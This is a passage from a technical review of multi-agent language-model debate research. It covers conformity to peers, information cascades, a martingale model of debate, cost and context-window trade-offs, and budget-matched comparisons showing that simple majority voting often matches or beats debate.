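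The models may not even be counting agents. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) asked each question twice, inserted a wrong answer six times in between, and varied only who appeared to be giving it. They tested six open models with up to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

| Text inserted before the second answer | Correct answers lost (%) |
| --- | --- |
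| A request to double-check | 10.3 |
| Wrong answer, no speaker | 66.5 |
| Wrong answer from six numbered people | 57.4 |
| Wrong answer from a panel of experts | 79.4 |

Most of the effect remained when the text was not attributed to any speaker. In a separate test on two of the models, a single unattributed line reversed 92% of correct answers, while six named speakers reversed 63%. Larger models may respond differently, but an experiment that shows an agent answers from three peers and attributes its changes to social pressure may mostly be measuring the effect of repeated text. In the concert debate, A reads the figure 38 at least twice, and that alone could account for part of its change.

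### What the source contributes

The expert panel in Hu and Qu's experiment added 13 points to the effect of the bare text, so the named source matters. Batra and colleagues tested which descriptions of a peer matter most by introducing it as either a professor or a member of the public, with either a strong or a poor record on similar questions. Changing the record from poor to strong multiplied the odds of adopting the peer's answer by between 1.8 and 6.7, depending on the model. Changing the status made almost no difference on two models and roughly doubled the odds on the third. All three models gave a professor with a poor record less weight than a peer with no description. Giving more weight to record than to status is reasonable if the record is real, but in this experiment the record was only a phrase in the prompt.

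Agents also favour text labelled as their own. When Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on an agent's earlier response and a peer's, without changing the text, the odds shifted by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7 toward whichever response was now labelled as the agent's own. This preference works against convergence, and its effect can be large. When Laustsen and colleagues removed the listener's previous answer and explanation from its prompt, the influence of Llama-70B on Qwen-72B rose from 0.13 to 0.76, although Llama itself responded to Qwen exactly as before. A system that shows agents only their peers' messages may therefore produce agreement that would disappear if each agent could also see what it had written.

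Designers can increase the pressure on agents to agree by telling them how they relate to one another. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added a description of these relationships to each agent's instructions without changing the debate procedure. The descriptions covered how favourably the agents regarded one another, how much they believed one another, or how readily they responded to one another's proposals. Teams of three different models then debated for three rounds.

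One team combined Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-3-32B and Mixtral-8x22B. When it described the models as welcoming one another's proposals instead of resisting them, the share of initially divided exam questions that ended in unanimity rose from 33.8% to 76.9%, but the share of those unanimous answers that were correct fell from 66.9% to 58.4%. Multiplying these percentages shows that unanimous correct answers roughly doubled, from about 23% of the divided questions to 45%, while unanimous wrong answers nearly tripled, from about 11% to 32%.

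Accuracy was usually higher when the agents were told nothing about their relationships. On questions with known answers, entirely positive descriptions made the majority answer less accurate in 10 of 12 comparisons, and even neutral descriptions lowered both agreement and accuracy in all 12. The results also varied by team. A group of GPT models agreed more under positive than negative descriptions in only one of six comparisons on such questions. Positive relationships were more useful in a simulation where the goal was coordination, with agents sharing a fishing ground that collapsed if they took too much.

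### Why the listener matters more than the speaker

The same message can reverse one model's answer and leave another's unchanged. Across three tasks, Laustsen and colleagues measured how much each model was swayed as a listener and how much it swayed others as a speaker. The averages varied more among listeners (standard deviation 0.19) than among speakers (0.10), so the listener's identity was a better predictor of the outcome. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the share of agents that gave in to a majority, at least in words, ranged from 8% for one Qwen model to 90% for a Llama model.

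A model that answers consistently can still be persuaded. When Gemma-27B judged whether texts were sarcastic, it gave the same answer in all ten attempts for 99.95% of the texts, yet its influence score as a listener was 0.89. It had put about 92% of the texts in the same category, although the two categories were roughly equal in size, so its consistency reflected bias more than knowledge. Larger models were no harder to persuade once researchers looked only at pairs of different models. In 7–15% of exchanges, depending on the task, the listener became more likely to repeat its original answer after the other model disagreed.

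These tests used one exchange and two possible answers, and the largest model had 72 billion parameters. But they show why testing each model alone won't predict how a mixed team behaves. If a model that changes its answer easily debates one that rarely does, they will tend to settle on the second model's answer, whether or not it is right.

Batra and colleagues also traced how a peer's message influences the listener's answer inside the network. Most language models use attention, which lets each new fragment of text draw on earlier parts of the prompt. The researchers left the peers' messages in place but stopped later text from drawing on them through attention. This removed all of the measured influence in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and about 80% of it in Qwen3.5-9B. Three quarters of Qwen's layers instead carry information forward in a running memory, which blocking attention does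 not affect. The experiment confirms that the messages themselves cause the changes, but inspecting only attention would miss about a fifth of the influence in such a model.

### When it makes sense to follow the others

Giving way to a majority need not be a failure of reasoning. Suppose that 40 and 38 are the only possible answers, that neither is likelier at the outset, and that each agent is right with probability p, independently of the others. A's own answer counts as evidence for 40, and the answers from B and C count as evidence for 38. The odds that 38 is right are then

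(p/(1−p))² × (1−p)/p = p/(1−p)

If p is 0.7, the odds are 7 to 3 in favour of 38, so A should switch, even though switching makes it wrong in this case.

If B and C always make the same mistakes, C's answer adds nothing to B's, and A's answer is as likely to be right as theirs. A may also be able to check its work. If checking raises A's chance of being right to 0.95, the probability that 38 is right falls to about 22%, even with two independent opponents, and A should keep its answer. Following others therefore makes sense when they are informed, their errors are independent, and the agent has no good way to check for itself. Copies of one model are unlikely to make independent errors, because they share the same training.

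Hussain and Nielbo's results partly fit this reasoning. They measured how often models kept a right answer when four peers gave a wrong one, and how often models with a wrong answer accepted a right one from their peers.

| | Kept a right answer (%) | Accepted a right answer (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General exam questions (MMLU) | 74.9 | 59.6 |
| Expert science questions (GPQA) | 41.1 | 70.0 |
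| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 17.8 | 94.3 |

The less a model could verify, the more it followed its peers in either direction. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) likewise reports more conformity on tasks that models solve less reliably. Following peers is sensible for an agent with no evidence of its own, but such an agent cannot tell when its peers are wrong.

Hussain and Nielbo tried five instructions telling agents to be more independent, and every clear gain in resisting wrong peers came with a loss in accepting right ones. The strongest instruction, which asked the model to reflect on its answer, improved resistance on the general exam questions by 7.9 points but reduced acceptance by 15.3. Both improved only when models worked through the question before answering, on subjects such as mathematics where the answer can be derived. Resistance then rose by 7.2 points and acceptance by 9.6. On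 questions of recall, working through the question made no clear difference. If the agents in the concert problem checked the arithmetic, A would have reason to keep its answer, and B and C would have reason to change theirs.

### What happens in large groups

Following others can be sensible for each agent and still mislead the group. Suppose agents answer one after another, and the first two happen to make the same mistake. The third has reason to go along with them even if its own calculation gives a different answer. The fourth sees three matching answers, but the third added no new evidence. Economists call this an information cascade, in which a few early answers can determine all the later ones.

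Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted a well-known experiment on people to test 13 models for herding. Each agent chose 4 of 48 new songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some populations, agents could see how often earlier agents had recommended each song. For each model, the researchers ran eight populations of 720 agents with these counts and the songs in random order, eight with the counts and the songs ranked by popularity, and one without counts.

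Seeing the counts made different songs win in different populations. When the songs were ranked by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later success better than the songs' appeal in the population without counts did, for all 13 models. In the original experiment on people, good songs tended to recover, and later choices moved closer to independent taste in 15 of 16 populations. The models showed no such consistent recovery. The comparison is rough, because people listened to the songs and downloaded them, while the agents only read lyrics. More capable models copied others' choices less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level, so newer models may copy even less. The agents had no right answer to find and exchanged no arguments, so a cascade could start more easily here than in a debate.

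Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, studied factual claims instead, using eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters. He measured how a model's confidence in a claim changed after it read a peer's. If the agent starts at x, the peer is at z and the agent ends at x′, the weight it gives the peer is

λ = (x′ − x)/(z − x)

A weight λ of 0 means the agent ignores its peer, and a weight of 1 means it adopts the peer's position. Classical theories of consensus assume agents average one another's opinions, which keeps λ between 0 and 1. But when the agent and its peer were at least 30 percentage points apart, λ was negative in 5–24% of exchanges, depending on the model, meaning the agent moved away from its peer.

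The models also tended to drift in one direction whatever their peers believed. If each round adds a small amount b to the group's average confidence m, then after T rounds

m(T) = m(0) + bT

until it reaches certainty. With a drift of only 0.02 per round, a group that begins at 30% confidence reaches 90% after 30 rounds. This could produce agreement on a false claim even if most agents began by doubting it.

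To see where such drifts lead, Dhayalkar fitted an update rule to each model and simulated populations of 10,000 agents. Populations based on four of the eight models usually came to believe the false claims. How the agents were linked explained almost none of the variation in their final average confidence, but the wording of their messages could matter a great deal. With Qwen2.5-7B, average confidence ended at 76% with neutral messages and 48% with assertive ones. Groups of twelve real agents supported the simulations, since changing the links moved their final confidence in false claims by at most 11 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82.

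This seems to conflict with the finding that network layout affects the accuracy of debates on reasoning tasks. The results probably differ because the agents sent different kinds of messages. Dhayalkar's agents sent a confidence figure in fixed wording, so no worked solutions passed between them.

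## Debate compared with a simple vote

Agents that debate usually answer better than one agent alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) puts the typical gains at between a few percentage points and about 10–15%. Advocates of debate attribute the gain to the exchange. The rival explanation is that a debate starts with several answers, and a majority vote among several answers already works better than relying on one. If so, the software could take that vote on the opening answers and skip the discussion.

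In the concert problem, only A starts with the right answer, 40, so the vote is wrong and only discussion can correct it. If B had also started with 40, the vote would already be right, and discussion could only preserve that result or make it worse. Debate is worth using only if it corrects wrong votes more often than it overturns right ones, and by enough to justify the extra computation.

### Why counting answers helps

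Suppose a question has two possible answers and each of five agents is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The majority is right if three, four or five agents are right, which has a probability of

0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

The vote is right about 68% of the time, although each agent is right only 60% of the time. With 25 such agents, the vote is right about 85% of the time. Choi and colleagues prove more generally that if the right answer is the most likely one, the vote's probability of being right approaches 1 as the number of agents grows, even if each agent gives that answer with a probability well below one half. For example, if each agent gives the right answer, 40, with probability 0.4 and each of six wrong answers with probability 0.1, a large enough vote would almost certainly pick 40.

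Voting also amplifies mistakes. If each agent independently has a 0.4 probability of being right and there is only one wrong answer, a vote of five is right only 32% of the time, and adding agents makes it worse. Copies of one model tend to favor wrong answers on the same questions, where a vote can't help but a useful discussion could.

### The argument that debate changes nothing on average

Choi and colleagues argue that a round of debate adds nothing, on average, to an agent's chance of being right. Their mathematical model of the agents has four premises:

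1. An agent's belief consists of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one believes the right answer to degree 3/5, or 0.6. These counts define what statisticians call a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible set of answer probabilities is.
2. The agent draws a set of answer probabilities from that distribution and then draws its answer from those probabilities. Taken together, the two draws give each answer as often as its share of the counts, so this agent is right 60% of the time.
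3. After reading a round of answers, the agent adds one to an answer's count for every agent that gave it. Its own last answer counts too.
4. The agents whose answers it reads, itself included, hold on average the same belief as it does. This is true if all agents start with the same counts and everyone reads everyone, because they then make identical updates.

Write p for the agent's belief in the right answer and S for the sum of its counts, so that its count for the right answer is pS. If it reads n answers, pn of them are right on average. Its expected new belief is

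(pS + pn)/(S + n) = p(S + n)/(S + n) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which goes up and down but has no tendency to grow. In this model, the agent's belief in the right answer is also a martingale, however many rounds the debate lasts.

Take five agents, each with counts of 3 right and 2 wrong. On average, three of their five answers are right, so the expected new belief is (3 + 3)/(5 + 5) = 6/10, the same as before. In any one debate, the belief can still move a long way:

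| Right answers among the five | Probability | Each agent's new belief in the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.8 |

This result is for individual agents, but the table is also enough to work out the accuracy of a vote taken after the debate. All five agents have read the same answers, so they hold the same belief, somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8. Averaging the accuracy of a five-agent vote over the possible beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, gives about 67%, slightly worse than the 68% from voting on the opening answers. A later vote can't undo an unlucky first round, because that round lowers every agent's belief at once.

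The argument depends most on the third premise, under which a peer's message counts only as one more vote, whatever reasoning came with it. An agent that holds 40 is then as easy to sway as one that holds 38. Real agents do not quite fit this premise, since the GPT-4o agents that Hao and colleagues tested were somewhat more likely to adopt right answers than wrong ones. The martingale is therefore best read as a baseline for debate among agents that cannot tell a good solution from a bad one. Designers can try to make debate favor right answers, and some of their methods work.

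The fourth premise fails when agents see different answers or start with different beliefs. In a ring of four agents where only one starts with the right answer, the agent opposite never reads that answer and falls behind the others. In a team of different models, a strong agent's belief in the right answer can fall toward the average while a weak agent's rises. Choi and colleagues show that the team's pooled belief can still be a martingale if all agents read one another's answers and have the same total count, in which case debate spreads the team's knowledge among the agents without adding to it.

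### What the first comparison found

Choi and colleagues tested the theory with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and five copies of Llama-3.1-8B, two small open models, on seven tasks of 100 to 300 questions each. The table compares a vote on the five opening answers with a vote after two rounds of debate in which each copy reads the others' answers.

| Accuracy (%) | Qwen, vote | Qwen, debate | Llama, vote | Llama, debate |
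| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 99.0 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 94.0 | 88.7 | 87.3 | 79.3 |
| Medical exam questions | 79.4 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 78.7 |
| Formal logic | 54.0 | 55.6 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| Choosing how a passage continues | 80.3 | 80.3 | 69.3 | 67.7 |
| Common-sense questions | 83.0 | 85.7 | 78.0 | 72.7 |
| Picking the more helpful or harmless reply | 48.7 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
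| Average | 76.9 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 69.3 |

For Qwen, this was the best of nine debate designs. For Llama, a version in which agents read only some of the others did slightly better, at 69.9%. The vote scored higher on average with both models, although it used 5 answers per question and the debate produced 15. More discussion made the results worse, with Qwen's average falling to 71.1% after three rounds and 70.5% after five.

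The average combines results that vary by task and model. With Qwen, debate trails the vote only because of arithmetic. On the other six tasks, the vote scores 73.2% and debate 73.4%. With Llama, the vote still leads by about two and a half points when arithmetic is left out. Choi and colleagues give a single figure for each debate design, with no measure of spread, so differences of a point or two mean little. On formal logic, for example, Qwen's debate beat the vote by two questions out of 126.

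They also tracked whether the average accuracy of the individual agents stayed level, as the theory predicts. With Qwen, it stayed at about 80% over five rounds of medical questions but fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. On arithmetic, the series starts at 54.0%, far below the 81.4% the model scored alone, probably because it begins after the first exchange and so leaves out the largest fall. The theory treats debate as a fair game, which has no downward drift, so the agents did worse on arithmetic than it predicts.

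The differences were smaller with stronger models. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote and the best debate scored within half a point of each other on both tasks tested. With three copies of GPT-4, a vote and one round of debate differed by at most one point on each of four tasks. Debate had its clearest advantage on the medical questions, when copies of Qwen2.5-7B played roles such as doctor and psychologist. Debate scored 84.2% and the vote 82.4%, a difference of five questions.

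Grading may explain some of debate's earlier wins. Choi and colleagues told every agent to put its final answer in a fixed format so that the software could find it reliably. On school maths, debate then scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. When they instead used the answer-extraction rules from the original 2023 debate experiments, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. Those rules missed correct answers in untidy responses, and missed more of them in the opening answers than after debate, so a gain in accuracy measured this way can partly reflect tidier responses.

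### What a debate costs

Companies usually charge for language models by the token, the fragment of text in which models read and write. A debate uses more tokens than its number of answers suggests, because agents keep rereading one another. Suppose n agents go through R rounds, counting the opening one. The question is q tokens long, each solution is m tokens long, and after the opening round every agent reads the question and all n latest solutions. The totals are then

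tokens written = nRm

tokens read = nRq + n²(R − 1)m

Suppose n agents debate a question of q tokens for R rounds, each writing a solution of m tokens per round. A vote on nR independent answers also writes nRm tokens but reads only nRq. With three agents, three rounds, a question of 100 tokens and solutions of 300, both methods write 2,700 tokens. The vote reads 900 and the debate 6,300, so the debate uses 2.5 times as many tokens in total. With ten agents, the debate uses six times as many as the vote, because its reading grows with the square of the number of agents. Providers usually charge less for reading than for writing, so the bill rises less steeply than the token count.

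A budget-matched comparison gives debate and a simple vote the same amount of computation, measured by the number of answers, the tokens written or the total cost. Matching the number of answers favors debate because it leaves out the extra computation models use to read each other's answers.

### Nine votes against three agents in three rounds

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran the broadest of these tests. They used 23 open models from eleven developers, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, ranging from 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. For each model, they compared a three-round debate among three copies, which produces nine answers, with a vote on nine independent answers.

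| Average over 23 models (%) | One agent | Debate | Vote of nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate clearly beat a single agent on every task except arithmetic, where most models were already near 100%. Against a simple vote of nine, debate tied on three tasks and lost by 2.3 points on common-sense questions, the only difference that chance would not easily explain. Debate and voting generated almost the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total and took 1.6 times as long.

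Discussion made the agents more accurate overall: across all agents and questions, 7.6% of cases changed from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong. But a debate produces nine answers and counts only the final three, which come from agents that have influenced one another. A simple vote counts nine independent answers, which improves accuracy at least as much as discussion does.

In a separate test with teams of different models, Ferreira and colleagues varied the length of the debate. Average accuracy rose from 84.6% with no exchange to 87.2% after one, then stayed within about half a point through four exchanges. Debates can therefore stop early with little loss of accuracy.

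Ferreira and colleagues also found two hidden errors that could have decided the result. Some models that reason at length filled their context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, with the debate so far and had no room left to answer. The software then marked the empty answers wrong. Debate trailed the vote by 1.84 points before the researchers fixed this, and by 0.06 points with larger windows.

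The other error gave debate an advantage on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, where debate led the vote by 3.2 points. The software had limited eight models to 4,096 tokens of reasoning instead of the intended 40,960, so their independent attempts often broke off before reaching an answer. Agents in a debate were less affected because they could start from a peer's conclusion. With the intended limit, debate scored 54.3% and the vote 54.9%.

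### When reading leaves less room to think

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, counted reading and reasoning against the same limit. If an agent has a window of W tokens, must read a question of q tokens and n − 1 peer messages of m tokens each, and loses c tokens to overhead, the room left for its own reasoning is

g = W − q − c − (n − 1)m

Debate leaves each agent less room to reason than a simple vote does, because the agent must also fit its peers' messages in its context window. Suppose the window holds 2,000 tokens, the question takes up 150, overhead takes up 50, and each message is 300 tokens long. An agent that votes without reading its peers has 1,800 tokens left for reasoning. In a debate among five agents, each reads four messages and has 600 tokens left. In a debate among seven, each reads six messages and has no tokens left.

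Reading could still help if it raised the accuracy that an agent would reach with unlimited room. Suppose that ceiling is 80%, and that a voting agent reaches its ceiling but a debating agent reaches only nine tenths of its own. Debate would then have to raise the ceiling to about 89% to match voting. Nguyen and colleagues measured the change in the ceiling for four pairs of model and task, and found small increases and small decreases.

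They then compared the two methods at 980 combinations of window and group size, using Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Falcon3-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-12B on mathematics, exam and common-sense questions. The vote matched or beat debate at 93% of these combinations. The vote was significantly better at 57%, debate was significantly better at 0.5%, and there was no significant difference at the remaining 42.5%.

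The 93% figure depends heavily on the choice of windows. At 1,200 tokens, the vote led by 42 points, or by 13.7 once settings that left almost no room to reason were excluded. At 6,000 tokens, the lead was below one point. Ferreira and colleagues gave their models windows of up to 131,000 tokens, where the penalty for reading would normally disappear. The experiment shows that debate fails badly when space is tight, but mostly ties with the vote when space is ample, though the vote takes less computation.

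### Revising alone instead of together

A vote on opening answers gives agents no chance to revise, so debate might win just because it does. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested this in *The Cost of Consensus* by having ten copies of a model either debate or revise alone for three rounds, then vote. In a third condition, the agents read solutions to unrelated problems. The questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of school maths problems with awkward numbers, and from difficult MMLU subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

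| | Debate (%) | Unrelated solutions (%) | Revising alone (%) | Tokens per question, debate | Tokens per question, revising alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| Hard MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 17,401 | 6,170 |
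| Hard MMLU, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| Hard MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Agents that revised alone did better in all six comparisons, though the two Llama differences could be due to chance. They also used less than half as many tokens. On Qwen's maths problems, even solutions to other problems helped more than solutions to the problem at hand. Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest that the agents may have picked up useful arithmetic steps from the solutions to other problems.

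This experiment also used a cut-down version of the usual debate procedure. The software shortened each peer's reasoning to 140 tokens, and on the maths problems agents could write only 350 tokens per turn. Ministral abandoned 70% of its correct answers on those problems, and it might have kept more of them if it had seen complete solutions. The first row is based on 1,017 questions, and each of the others on 100.

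### Smaller tests and weaker evidence

Debate does win some equal-budget comparisons. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) compares debate with a single answer and a vote of three, allowing each method up to 960 tokens per question. Two agents argued and a moderator gave the verdict, so this was not a pure peer debate.

| Accuracy (%) | One answer | Vote of three | Debate |
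| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-step factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
| Multi-step factual questions, Ministral 3 8B | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 |
| School maths, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 |
| School maths, Ministral 3 8B | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 |

Debate beat the vote in two rows and was the best method in one. Even there, the nominal budgets were equal but the actual token use was not. On the factual questions, debates typically used 422 to 518 tokens, while votes used only 26 to 117. In the last row, the vote did unusually badly, probably because the temperature was too high for that model.

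The methods had similar overall accuracy, but they often got different questions right. On the factual questions with Llama, debate was the only one of the three methods to find the right answer 13.7% of the time, and it turned a right vote into a wrong answer 12.3% of the time. Choosing the best method for each question would have raised accuracy to 57.7%, but that would require knowing in advance which method to choose.

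*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) reports a much more lopsided result, with win rates of 82.5% for a simple method and 13.8% for debate. Five models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo) each drafted answers to 270 questions. In the simple method, GPT-4o read the five drafts and picked the best. In the debate, an agent defended each draft before GPT-4o chose a winner. The debate used about two and a half times as many tokens as the simple method.

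These figures are weak evidence about peer debate or majority votes, because the experiment didn't count answers and its agents defended drafts instead of revising their own. GPT-4o also graded the results, so it was partly grading its own choices. When Claude 3.5 Haiku graded them again, it agreed with GPT-4o only 68.4% of the time. The win rates, which are not accuracies, add up to 100% with those of two other methods, so they seem to divide the questions among four methods. The 13.8% is therefore not how often debate would beat the simple method alone. The experiment does suggest that asking a capable model to choose among drafts is another low-compute baseline that debate should have to beat.

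*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared a vote with a panel of agents with different roles on 300 claims, giving every method the same evidence. One 9-billion-parameter model judged 186 claims correctly on its own and 196 with a vote of five. On the panel, some agents proposed findings, another audited them, and ordinary software derived the verdict. The panel alone was right on only 153 to 164 claims because it declined to decide on almost half. Using the panel's verdict where it gave one and the single model's verdict elsewhere raised the total to 195, one fewer than the vote, with similar resources.

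Pavlíček and colleagues also describe two other budget-matched studies. One gave a single model call and five multi-agent designs the same limit on reasoning tokens, and the single call was the best or indistinguishable from the best. The other matched running time, and debate scored 1.3 points higher than a vote, a difference within the margin of error.

### Whether these tests are fair to debate

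Most of this evidence comes from small models, often with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which may be too weak to recognise a good argument. If so, their failures would not apply to stronger models. Debate did not outperform voting with GPT-4 or Qwen2.5-32B either, which is evidence against this explanation, but both models are old by now. A search for budget-matched tests on the frontier models of late 2026 found none.

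The closest evidence on the strongest models is Morandi's experiment with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which a vote matched five rounds of debate on school maths. But both methods scored 99%, leaving little room for improvement. Ferreira and colleagues left frontier models out for this reason. It is a good reason to test those models on harder questions, since the results for small models may not hold for the strongest ones.

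The tasks also suit voting, because most have a short answer that software can count. People often ask language models for reports, plans or computer programs, where no two answers match and a simple vote isn't possible. For those tasks, debate has to be compared with other ways of combining drafts. Ferreira and colleagues had models write biographies of 40 computer scientists and checked what share of the verifiable claims were true. Debate scored 55.6%, hardly better than one agent's 54.6%, while the pooled claims from nine independent biographies scored 64.6%. Part of that lead comes from the pooling, which limits the effect of one bad draft. The pooled claims are also not a readable biography, so the test doesn't show which method would produce the best finished text.

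The last objection is that copies of one model can give each other little new information. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solo and Consistency*, therefore used a team of three agents, drawn from Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1-nano and Mistral-small-3.2, over three rounds. They compared plain debate with a vote on many answers from the same three models, and with a debate in which a small trained network selects which earlier solutions each agent sees.

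| | Vote (%) | Plain debate (%) | Trained debate (%) | Cost of vote as a share of plain debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard maths | 64.0 | 65.7 | 68.2 | 108% |
| Hard science (GPQA Diamond) | 62.7 | 67.5 | 68.7 | 57% |
| Hard exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 66.2 | 63.7 | 66.3 | 79% |

Plain debate beat the vote on two of the three benchmarks, and trained debate beat it on all three. The science result is the best evidence here for debate. The vote in the table cost much less than debate, but a vote by Grok alone cost 91% as much as debate and scored only 63.3%. Ye and colleagues conclude that their method settles whether debate is worthwhile, but the data are too weak to support that. Each benchmark had 100 test questions, the scores varied by about two to three points, and the lead on exam questions was 0.2 points.

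Ferreira and colleagues tested mixed teams on a much larger scale and found a small advantage for the vote. Across 80 teams of three different models, debate averaged 88.4%, while a vote among nine answers from the same models averaged 89.4%. The gap was nearly the same on a second set of questions. Debate led by 0.4 points in teams of only strong models, and it tied with the vote in teams of five agents drawn from four models. Debate is therefore most likely to beat a vote in capable mixed teams, though its advantage in these tests was tiny.

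The network in the trained debate had also learned from about 100 to 150 questions with known answers, which the simple vote did not use. Ferreira and colleagues let the vote use known answers in a simpler way, by weighting each model's answers by its accuracy when working alone. On the 80 teams, this widened the vote's lead from 1.04 to 1.35 points.

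## When discussion adds something a vote cannot

In Choi and colleagues' neutral model, debate doesn't help on average because right answers attract agents no more strongly than wrong ones. A debate can do better if its design or its agents' ability makes right answers attract agents more strongly. Whether debate helps depends on which of the model's assumptions fails and in which direction.

| Assumption of the neutral model | How it can fail | Effect on the average belief in the right answer |
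| --- | --- | --- |
| Every answer counts once | Agents give more weight to confident peers | Rises if confident peers are right more often, falls if they are wrong more often |
| Agents only count answers | Agents also check the solutions | Rises if the checks favour the right answer |
| All agents hold the same belief on average | Models or roles differ | Rises for agents that listen to better-informed peers, falls for agents that listen to worse-informed ones |
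| Opening answers are random draws | The software selects a varied set | Starts from a different point, with no tendency to rise afterwards |

### Weighting answers by confidence

The same five agents as before start with counts of 3 right and 2 wrong and a belief of 0.6. If each answer they read adds a weight based on its author's confidence, instead of adding one, their average belief after one round depends on which agents are more confident.

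| Weight of each right answer | Weight of each wrong answer | Average belief after one round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.54 |

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that if agents start alike and all read one another, their average belief in the right answer tends to rise when more confident answers are more often right. Mathematicians call such a quantity a submartingale. Confidence has no effect if all the agents are equally confident, whether their confidence is high or low.

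The weights help only if more confident answers are more likely to be right. Confidence is calibrated when, for example, answers given with 90% confidence are right nine times out of ten. Language models' confidence often isn't calibrated. In *CRAwDAD*, a paper for the 2026 AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems, Vamosi and Forkert had two models debate and found them about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The models were still more likely to give way to a confident opponent. Their instructions told them to be confident, which may have made the problem worse.

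Researchers can correct the models' confidence scores afterwards by comparing them with results on questions whose answers are known. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) reports that this raised accuracy on exam questions from 80.1% to 83.5% in one debate between GPT-4o-mini and Microsoft's Phi. Both figures come from debates, so they don't show whether debate, with or without the correction, would beat a vote.

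Confidence can also decide the final count. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes ReConcile, a system that adds up the adjusted confidence behind each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. If A gives 40 with an adjusted confidence of 0.9, while B and C give 38 with 0.3 and 0.4, then 40 wins by 0.9 to 0.7. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) uses past accuracy instead of stated confidence. Each agent looks up similar past debates and marks a peer's answer as reliable if that peer was usually right in them.

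Zhu and colleagues instead trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to report calibrated confidence and to use it. Each agent rates its confidence in its answer from 0 to 10. If w is that score rescaled to between 0 and 1, the reward for confidence is proportional to log(w) when the answer is right and log(1 − w) when it is wrong. An agent that is right 60% of the time receives −0.67 on average if it reports 0.6 and −0.98 if it reports 0.9, so overstating its confidence lowers its reward. The agent is also rewarded for being right after it has read its peers' answers and scores, which teaches it how much weight to give them.

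### Starting with more varied answers

Debates rarely reach the right answer if no agent proposes it at the start. Zhu and colleagues therefore sampled ten opening answers and kept five that included as many different answers as possible. With Qwen, at least one of the five was right on 91% of questions, up from 79%, and with Llama on 90%, up from 74%.

This selection makes the right answer more likely to enter the debate, but not more persuasive once there. It can also weaken a correct majority. Suppose that eight of ten solutions to the concert problem give 40, one gives 38 and one gives 58. The selection keeps both wrong answers among the five agents, so support for 40 falls from 80% to 60%. Zhu and colleagues' proof that variety helps assumes that debates with more distinct answers are at least as likely to succeed. In their ordinary debates, variety correlated only weakly with the gain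 from debating (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

The table averages their results over six benchmarks.

| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vote on five opening answers | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Plain debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Debate from varied answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
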